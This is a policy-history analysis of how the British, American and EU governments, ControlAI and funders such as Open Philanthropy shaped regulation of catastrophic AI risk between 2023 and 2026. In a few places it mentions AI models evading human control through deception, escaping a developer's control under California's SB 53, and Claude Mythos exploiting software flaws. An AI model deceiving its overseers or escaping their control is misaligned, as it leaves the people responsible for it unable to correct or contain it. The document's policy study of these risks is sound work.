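Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, didn't select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and didn't direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive and argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other organisations also pay for congressional fellows. One of their examples, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, was running a group of six AI fellows with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

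The claim about selection was weaker than it sounded. According to a 2022 document, the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but they didn't need to hold any particular worldview. However, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) overstated its case by calling the influence covert, since Horizon listed its fellows on its website.

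Neither side showed that a fellow had changed a senator's mind. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office worked mainly on biotechnology, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on a law about computer chips. Offices that take an AI fellow are probably already interested in AI. Fellows could still have a lot of influence that is hard to see, by deciding which experts get a meeting or which paragraph stays in a draft. Researchers could start to measure that influence by comparing offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

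### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, had no contacts among British parliamentarians when it began writing to them in late 2024 to offer briefings of about 45 minutes. In each briefing, its staff explained the risk and then asked the politician to sign a public statement.

By mid-May 2025 the group had briefed over 70 politicians, and a third of them had signed the statement, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez (2025), who led the work. By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings. Of these, 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, she writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. *How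 effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that the statement had 125 signatures on 5 May 2026, 93 of them from Westminster.

The statement is much milder than a call for a ban. It says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce the binding AI regulation it had promised. Extinction appears only in the first sentence, which says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk. A politician could sign the statement without thinking extinction likely. Even so, the staffers and members who saw an early draft had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

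García Martínez found it more effective to show politicians the list of people who had signed the 2023 extinction statement than to tell them herself that AI might cause extinction. When she made the claim herself, she had to prove it, whereas politicians who read the list wanted to know why the signatories were worried. She also recommends following up repeatedly, using plain language and press cuttings, asking for introductions, and suggesting a specific next step for the politician.

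Her account suggests that officials, at least in Britain, were more often unaware of AI risk than hiding their worries about it. About 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, and many were surprised to learn that nobody programs an AI system to deceive its users. But fear of standing out also mattered. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, they came more easily because supporters introduced their colleagues and signing looked less risky.

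The figures roughly support this. lgonza reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. If a third of the first 70 signed, and 48.5% of all 160 or so, the rate among the later 90 was about

$$\frac{160 \times 0.485 - 70 \times 0.333}{90} \approx 60\%$$

This estimate is rough, since the sources count meetings and people differently and some early contacts may have signed later. Still, García Martínez had started with members who were interested in AI, so one might have expected the rate to fall. The same arithmetic gives about 78 signatures from people who had a meeting and nearly 50 from people who didn't. lgonza attributes 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents.

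These briefings don't show how an average parliamentarian would respond, because the people briefed had an interest in AI, had answered an unsolicited email, or had been introduced by a supporter. All had agreed to spend 45 minutes on the subject. ControlAI didn't ask them for a probability before and after the briefing, and García Martínez notes that politicians are too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. She also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

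lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and concludes that it was among the fastest and cheapest. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. But lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, as they acknowledge, and the campaigns asked for very different things. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion and won a climate law within three and a half years, which is a good deal more than ControlAI has achieved.

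### From signatures to a bill

Signatures led to some parliamentary work. Two House of Lords debates in January 2026 dealt with superintelligence. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment drafted with ControlAI's input that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. By the end of July, Fortune (2026) had reported on the campaign's demand that the government recognise superintelligence as a security threat.

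On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that evening, too late to have prompted the bill, but his resignation may well have helped attract signatures to a letter that ControlAI published three days later. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel. The government declined, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

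On 19 November another supporter, Ben Lake, led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Lake mentioned Coxon's warning beforehand, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Kingdon's theory fits these months well, because the resignation brought attention and ControlAI already had a bill and a list of willing politicians. It also fits the government's refusal, since only two of Kingdon's three conditions had been met.

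### Briefings in North America

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes one campaigner's 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. ControlAI later briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee. In Canada, one of its staff met 100 lawmakers over a similar period. Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* credits this work with prompting a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. The witnesses included people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, so direct briefing still relied on established institutes for experts.

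Briefings can also make politicians less worried. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that after months of talks with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the House's AI task force, said more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. His co-chair, Ted Lieu, had said in 2023 that AI "freaked out" even him, but a year later he wanted someone to name the specific harm before he would legislate. In Britain, lgonza counted 314 AI-related meetings with ministers at the technology department in about a year, and industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one.

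There appears to be no randomised trial of briefings about AI risk. The experiment that emailed state legislators about AI policy measured whether they engaged with the material, not what they believed about catastrophe. In a more encouraging trial on child and family policy, Max Crowley and colleagues (2021) randomly chose which congressional offices to connect with researchers, and the connected offices later made more use of research in the bills they introduced.

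ControlAI could run something similar by inviting a random half of a legislature this year and the other half next year. Suppose 8% of the first half had signed after a year, against 2% of the second. The comparison would include everyone invited, even those who ignored the email, so a few unusually receptive people couldn't explain the difference. Supporters would probably talk to colleagues in the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

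### Official science

Governments may find it easier to cite scientists they appointed themselves. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report for this purpose. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, and Bengio and colleagues had full control of the content. A minister who quotes the report is harder to accuse of listening only to alarmists, because the people listed on it include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had called the pause letter's dangers science fiction, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer AI Impacts' survey.

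In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the first edition of the report in a speech at the Munich Security Conference and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". García Martínez then quoted Kyle and the report in her briefings. Though authoritative, the report did not keep existential risk on the agenda. Governments had moved away from the subject at the Paris summit, held the same week as Kyle's speech and less than a month after the first edition came out.

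The clearest official use of expert evidence came on 30 November 2026 and involved Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023 that tests frontier models. In de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham read the main conclusion to a parliamentary committee.

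He had the letter published the same day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised that when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, he would seek an international agreement on keeping humans in control, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Burnham had other reasons to act. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and a cyberattack, which he thought was AI-assisted, had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. He called the growth in AI's salience since July "unbelievable", so the prime minister was already paying attention when the letter arrived. The letter probably had more effect on how firmly he spoke and what he asked for than on whether he raised the subject.

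The institute can offer evidence that campaigners can't, because companies let it test models before release. But it isn't wholly independent of the network that Open Philanthropy funded. Leung, its first chief technology officer, had worked at GovAI and then OpenAI. Politico wrote in 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism, the movement behind much of that funding, largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI. When a prime minister gets the same warning from ControlAI, a GovAI paper and the institute, the three sources are therefore less independent than they seem.

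## Government action in 2023

The timing of events in 2023 rules out some popular explanations of why governments acted on AI. Britain announced its AI taskforce two weeks before the pause letter made the news, and European officials had been discussing rules for general-purpose models since 2021. The best evidence that anyone persuaded a leader comes from Rishi Sunak, who says a meeting with the heads of three AI companies persuaded him. AI clearly alarmed President Biden too, but his staff mostly described him as worried about fakes and scams.

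### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | EU governments agree a position on the AI Act that covers general-purpose AI |
| 13 March 2023 | Britain announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March | Britain publishes a light-touch white paper while the pause letter is making headlines |
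| 24 April | Britain gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 4 May | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and Biden drops in |
| 11 May | Two European Parliament committees back rules for foundation models |
| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
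| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces an AI safety summit |
| 14 June | The European Parliament adopts its position on the AI Act |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 13 September | Senator Chuck Schumer holds the first of nine Senate forums on AI |
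| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 30 October | Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |
| 6 December | A Senate forum discusses "doomsday scenarios" |
| 9 December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |

Political scientists would call this sequence a hoop test: an explanation must get the order right, but doing so doesn't prove it. The date that matters is when officials made a decision, usually some time before they announced it.

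Britain's taskforce is the clearest case. The government first announced it in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update to its foreign and defence strategy that RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates to 13 March. ChatGPT could have prompted the taskforce, but GPT-4 came out the next day and the pause letter two weeks later, so neither of those releases can have done so, although some officials may have known that GPT-4 was coming.

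The pause letter also came too late to affect the white paper. On 17 April a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act, wrote that they shared some of the letter's concerns and asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene a global summit. Britain announced a summit seven weeks later, but nobody involved seems to have said that the idea came from the members' request.

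The extinction statement came too late to explain the Downing Street meeting, but it could have contributed to the summit, which Britain announced a week after the statement. In Washington, the forum on doomsday scenarios took place five weeks after the executive order, so it can't have influenced the order.

### How Britain got from a light touch to a summit

British leaders had heard about extreme AI risks before and done little. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, recall that Boris Johnson asked the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". Policy didn't change. The government's 2021 AI strategy proposed some work on catastrophic risks in a section near the end. In July 2022 ministers asked regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones, and to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology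 itself. The white paper of March 2023 continued this approach, partly to encourage AI companies to base themselves in Britain, according to Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*

When the UK government announced the taskforce in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised "sovereign" British capabilities and better public services, and cited research suggesting that wide adoption of foundation models could triple national productivity growth. They mentioned safety often, but largely as a way to help the public trust and use the technology.

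By June the emphasis had changed. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had published an essay in April warning about a race to build "God-like" AI, so Downing Street knew his views when it appointed him. In the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth linked the job to the coming safety summit. On 7 September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to their statement to Parliament. It still had the £100 million it had in April, but its main job was now to find out what the most advanced models could do and how dangerous they were.

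Sunak says the meeting on 24 May prompted him to act. In Tools and Weapons' *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei told him that AI was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for its risks. Sunak thought about this overnight and told his team the next morning that they had to do something. *Sunak and AI leaders discuss 'existential threats' and disinformation fears* (Blewett, 2023) reported the meeting the same day. The forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI* reproduces the official statement, which lists existential threats among the risks discussed but still defends the white paper.

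There are reasons to discount Sunak's account a little. He was speaking three years later to the president of Microsoft, which employs him as an adviser. He also advises Anthropic, a paid role that he cleared with the committee that vets former ministers' jobs (ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025)). And he remembered the three men appearing together at an earlier congressional hearing, which doesn't seem to have taken place.

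Sunak plays a more active part in a second account, TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies on two people with knowledge of the meeting. They recalled that after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by bringing up the risks himself. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. This must be the extinction statement, which wasn't public yet. Perhaps Sunak had seen it early, since the three men must have signed before it came out, or perhaps the two sources merged this conversation with a later one. TIME also reports that Sunak invited the visitors to the summit at the meeting, whereas he remembers thinking of the summit afterwards.

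If Sunak raised the subject, he was probably worried already, and the company heads confirmed his worry rather than causing it. His advisers had had chances to hear about the risk. In The Spectator's *Mind games*, James Phillips, a former science adviser in Downing Street, recalls that researchers at technology companies told his team they were much closer to superintelligence than the public discussion suggested. Some said they didn't know how to control what they were building. Matt Clifford, who helped design the taskforce that spring, was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies, according to a profile in TIME.

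The public mood had changed as well. Hayward describes scientists issuing apocalyptic warnings and people panicking about ChatGPT as the government began telling journalists that it would take a harder line. Around the time of the meeting, industry figures were already calling the two-month-old white paper out of date, and officials were looking for ways to tighten it (RNA News' *Rishi Sunak races to tighten rules for AI*, a repost of a Guardian story). Most likely, advisers and events had already made Sunak generally concerned, and the meeting led him to act. The international summit was announced only two weeks after the meeting, so it is hard to believe the meeting was irrelevant.

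A week after the summit, Clifford gave MPs a less personal reason for the timing. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that companies would release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. He worried first about people using them to cause harm, and then about the "more catastrophic" risks of handing over control to AI. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still accept this argument for moving quickly.

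In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would test models for everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of all". But he treated a complete loss of control over AI as an unlikely extreme and said that people needn't lose sleep over it.

### What Bletchley produced

Sunak announced on 12 June that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. According to TIME, officials hadn't yet worked out what this meant. They asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a model independently. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request once it realised it could run its tests through a chat interface. Officials privately concluded that asking had been a mistake and that staying on good terms with the companies mattered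 more.

In the weeks before the summit, Sunak also pushed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. He largely succeeded. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also agreed to commission a scientific report and hold two more summits.

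Nine companies separately agreed to let a smaller group of governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford admitted to MPs that the declaration created no formal obligations beyond a public statement, and that the companies could in theory walk away from the testing agreement the next day. He said his team would probably have been happy in the summer just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

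Quartz reported that Britain still had no plans for a specific AI law. Sunak was convinced enough of the risk to create an institute and host a summit, but he thought regulating too early could stifle a useful technology.

### Two agendas in one American order

Washington already had an AI agenda before ChatGPT. In October 2022 the White House published a blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights", which dealt with discrimination, privacy and people's right to an explanation when an automated system affects them. After ChatGPT's release, company heads and researchers brought the same officials a second set of concerns, including the risk of human extinction.

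Policymakers sometimes took warnings about extinction as warnings about jobs. When Altman testified on 16 May, he said that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and he proposed licences for powerful models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's 2015 warning about extinction from superhuman machine intelligence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. A count of senators who had heard a warning about extinction would include Blumenthal, even though he understood it as a warning about jobs.

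The voluntary commitments of 21 July covered both agendas. The seven companies promised to let outsiders test their models for biological and cyber risks, protect their model weights from theft, label AI-generated content, and do research on bias and privacy. The White House could get these promises quickly because it needed no vote in Congress and gave itself no way to enforce them. Schumer's forums brought company heads, union leaders and researchers together with senators behind closed doors, but produced no major AI law that year.

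The executive order of 30 October covered much more than AI risk. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) lists the order's aims, which included privacy, civil rights, consumers, workers, innovation and competition as well as safety. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, describe heavy pressure from unions and civil rights groups, who wanted the White House to deal with harms people were already suffering.

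The part about catastrophe was short but real. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the government about the training and safety tests of very large models. The order defined the models of concern by what they might do:

- make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enable powerful cyberattacks
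- evade human control through deception

The last of these is close to loss of control as AI safety researchers describe it. Biden didn't ban or license anything, though.

Officials' accounts of Biden's own thinking mostly concern the broader agenda. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. He therefore gave priority to labelling AI-generated content, and he wanted to stop scammers from phoning older people in a relative's voice. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, remembered him demanding that officials work faster than the normal pace of government.

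Reed also mentioned that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" before the film, he saw plenty more to worry about. Two days later Fortune (2023) went further than Reed and reported that the film had helped inspire the order. The film may have made a rogue AI easier to picture, but it can't have started the process, because it only reached cinemas in mid-July. Biden had already joined the meeting with company heads in May and met AI experts and civil society advocates in San Francisco in June. When the companies made their commitments on 21 July, the White House said it was already preparing an order.

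If Biden was mainly worried about fakes, someone else probably supplied the executive order's clauses on weapons and deception. RAND staff are the obvious candidates, since they helped draft the order. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* describes it as "heavily shaped" by RAND. That may overstate RAND's role, because its known interests would explain the reporting rules much better than the sections on workers or civil rights. Still, Biden was in a hurry, which gave specialists a chance to add provisions he may never have thought about much.

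### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act based its rules on how an AI system is used. A system for screening job applicants would face strict rules, but a spam filter wouldn't. A general-purpose model fits badly into this scheme because one company may use it to screen applicants while another uses it to filter spam, and some of its dangers don't depend on any particular use.

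Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in the draft AI Act in a consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the talks between EU governments, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France took up the idea in 2022. By early December, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, the governments had agreed that providers of such systems should have some obligations.

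Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape these rules, so he has an interest in showing that the institute saw the problem early. But Agence Europe reported that governments discussed a French text on general-purpose AI on 17 May 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT therefore did not put the subject into the Act.

ChatGPT probably made the rules stronger. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 included separate duties for foundation models, which its committees had approved on 11 May, before the extinction statement. The final deal requires every provider to document its models and summarise the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose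 AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, consider this a significant shift from reactive to proactive regulation, though they question how enforceable it is.

The EU's deal on its AI law nearly failed. IBTimes UK's *EU Provides Final Seal Of Approval For World's First Artificial Intelligence Laws* describes a fierce last-minute dispute over general-purpose AI. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that companies making it regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with American ones. Wang's (2025) undergraduate thesis, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, uses process tracing and argues that smaller European firms had more influence than the multinationals because they shared the EU's wish for technological independence.

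A member of parliament could vote for the rules because they were worried about cyberattacks or copyright, or because they disliked American technology companies, without believing that AI might kill everyone.

### Industry, prestige, China and lobbying

Industrial strategy explains the start of the British taskforce better than concern about AI risk does. The government wanted growth and thought it would need its own models to get it. But it later turned the taskforce into a body that looks for dangers in companies' products, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about growth.

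National prestige also helps explain the summit. Ritchie and colleagues note that a House of Lords committee proposed a global AI summit in London in 2018, in a report where it also called the real risks of AI mundane. The wish to bring other countries together therefore came before the worry about catastrophe. The Times' Whitehall editor, quoted in The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, thought only one of Sunak's three aims had much to do with AI. The others were to show that Britain had recovered from its post-Brexit troubles and to improve Sunak's standing before an election. Heale reports that some in Downing Street saw technology as a chance for political wins.

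Prestige can partly explain why Britain chose AI safety as the summit's subject. Britain couldn't match America's companies or the EU's market, but no country yet led on AI safety. The United States seems to have noticed this too. During the summit, six days after Sunak announced Britain's safety institute, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that the United States would create its own. Harris also gave a speech elsewhere that competed with the summit for press attention. Raimondo told the other delegates that "we will compete as nations" (BNN Bloomberg (2023)), and ITPro Today contrasted Sunak's focus on doomsday scenarios with the White House's priorities. The United States may have created its institute because it feared AI or because Britain had one.

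Rivalry with China explains other American policies, such as the limits on chip exports that Biden introduced in October 2022, before ChatGPT. But rivalry would have been a reason to exclude China from the Bletchley summit, and Sunak invited it. He says that leaving China out would have been easier, but that any lasting rules would need both the United States and China. China joined the general sessions but not the one on testing. Clifford told MPs that this had always been the plan, since Western governments had no security cooperation with China.

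Lobbying by AI companies is a poor explanation of why governments worried about catastrophe in the first place. Telling a prime minister that its product might be an existential threat would be risky for a company that only wanted to avoid regulation. When binding rules were at stake in Brussels, OpenAI instead argued in 2022 that its general-purpose models weren't high-risk in themselves. The companies did have more access to leaders in May 2023 than anyone who was worried about them, and the form of the results suited them. Nearly everything they agreed to in Britain and the United States was voluntary, and Britain gave up on getting the models' weights. Byline Times (2023) also objected that Paul Christiano, who was part of the British taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021.

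### Belief and opportunity

Sunak is the only leader of 2023 who can be said with some confidence to have changed his beliefs about AI risk, or at least hardened them. Within weeks, he changed the purpose of an existing body. The Week reports that some of his own officials doubted he could organise a summit in six months, and that allies in Washington and Brussels found it an irritating distraction from their own plans. If he had wanted only prestige, he could have chosen an easier subject, such as AI in medicine. He apparently believed that a catastrophe was possible and worth preparing for, rather than likely.

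The evidence suggests that AI became a higher priority for Biden. He gave it more time and wanted faster action, but no official quoted by Boak and O'Brien described him as worried about extinction. The executive order included clauses on catastrophic risk because specialists who cared about them were able to take part in the drafting. In the EU, ChatGPT strengthened the case for proposals that had been circulating for over a year, and the members who voted for them didn't need to agree on why.

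ChatGPT could have created these opportunities without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Once voters were using the technology and journalists were asking about it, governments needed something to announce. Their announcements depended on who had a draft ready and who met with their leaders. In London, these were three men who had told the prime minister that their own products were beginning to surprise them.

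## Government reversal and return, 2024 to 2026

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the most important American policy of that year on AI risk, less than fifteen months after it was issued. His officials spent the next year playing down safety worries, although no survey had found that experts were less concerned. In April 2026, a model that was unusually good at hacking led the administration to return to testing AI before release. Officials mostly talked about cyberattacks rather than losing control of AI.

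### The retreat

The first setback came in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have let the state sue developers over disasters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Newsom wrote that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

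Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered officials to end the measures Biden's administration had adopted to regulate advanced models, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that he also suggested companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

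The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris declaration, but for nearly opposite reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text didn't deal well enough with national security.

Both countries then removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute a few days after the summit and dropped its work on bias. Peter Kyle announced the new name at the same Munich conference where he said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, so the change is poor evidence that British ministers had stopped worrying. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". But both bodies kept testing models, and the American one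 still existed a year later, when officials wanted more tests.

### Why policy changed when expert opinion didn't

The simplest explanation for the reversal in Washington is that a new party took power. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation, so Trump didn't need new evidence about AI to revoke it. That promise came six months before the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with its R1 model, so that shock can't have been the reason. The change of party can't explain the California veto, though, since Newsom is a Democrat and Trump hadn't yet won the election.

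Competition with China probably did more to shape what replaced the order. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A Brookings analysis found that the administration acknowledged risks but cared far more about deploying AI quickly and staying ahead of China. Someone can hold this view and still think AI is dangerous, because slowing down at home does little good if a rival carries on. Biden had restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and still imposed reporting rules on American companies a year later, but under Trump the rivalry became an argument against such rules.

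Industry lobbying also mattered, although the companies didn't all want the same thing. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz backed Trump in July 2024, partly because they disliked Biden's approach to AI. But Elon Musk, Trump's largest campaign donor, had supported SB 1047. In August 2025, too late to affect the repeal, Andreessen and Horowitz's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million in commitments to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger rules.

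Each of these explanations could be true even if no politician changed their mind about AI risk. A president who thought extinction equally unlikely in 2023 and 2025 could have acted the same way, and so could one who had never thought about it.

### The states carry on

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder law by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It drops the requirements for yearly audits and a shutdown switch. But it still put loss of control into California law during the federal retreat, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and contributing to mass casualties or very costly damage.

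New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Both states have Democratic governors and legislatures, so the laws aren't a sign that Republicans had become worried about AI risk.

The fight over these laws began before either was in force. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted, in a much larger budget bill, to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, defeating the companies and White House advisers who wanted it. Many senators objected because the ban threatened the states' own powers and the laws that protect children and musicians, and the vote was not about extinction.

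Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department then joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a White House proposal that would override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator. Platformer reports that officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety bills that they evidently supported. By June 2026 members of both parties in Congress had drafted a bill to override some state laws temporarily in exchange for a federal system.

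### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company briefed senior officials before the launch and limited access to about 40 technology companies. That same week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the biggest banks to an urgent meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirming that the two men "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers.

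Vance's reaction was more surprising. On a call that month with the heads of the largest AI companies, he said that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments couldn't defend them. People described the call to the Wall Street Journal, and SarkariForms' *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reposts the Journal's account. They said a White House briefing had helped alarm him. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a story of an AI takeover, a year earlier without any visible effect on policy. A concrete threat to hospitals affected him within weeks, perhaps because it was close and voters would blame the government for it.

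*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent was privately alarmed at how slowly the White House was moving. He seems to have persuaded other officials. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector.

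By early May the Commerce Department had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the White House preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models while still treating victory over China as essential. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that Hassett said on 6 May that future models which create vulnerabilities should have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Wiles and David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the president's AI adviser, quickly played down his remark.

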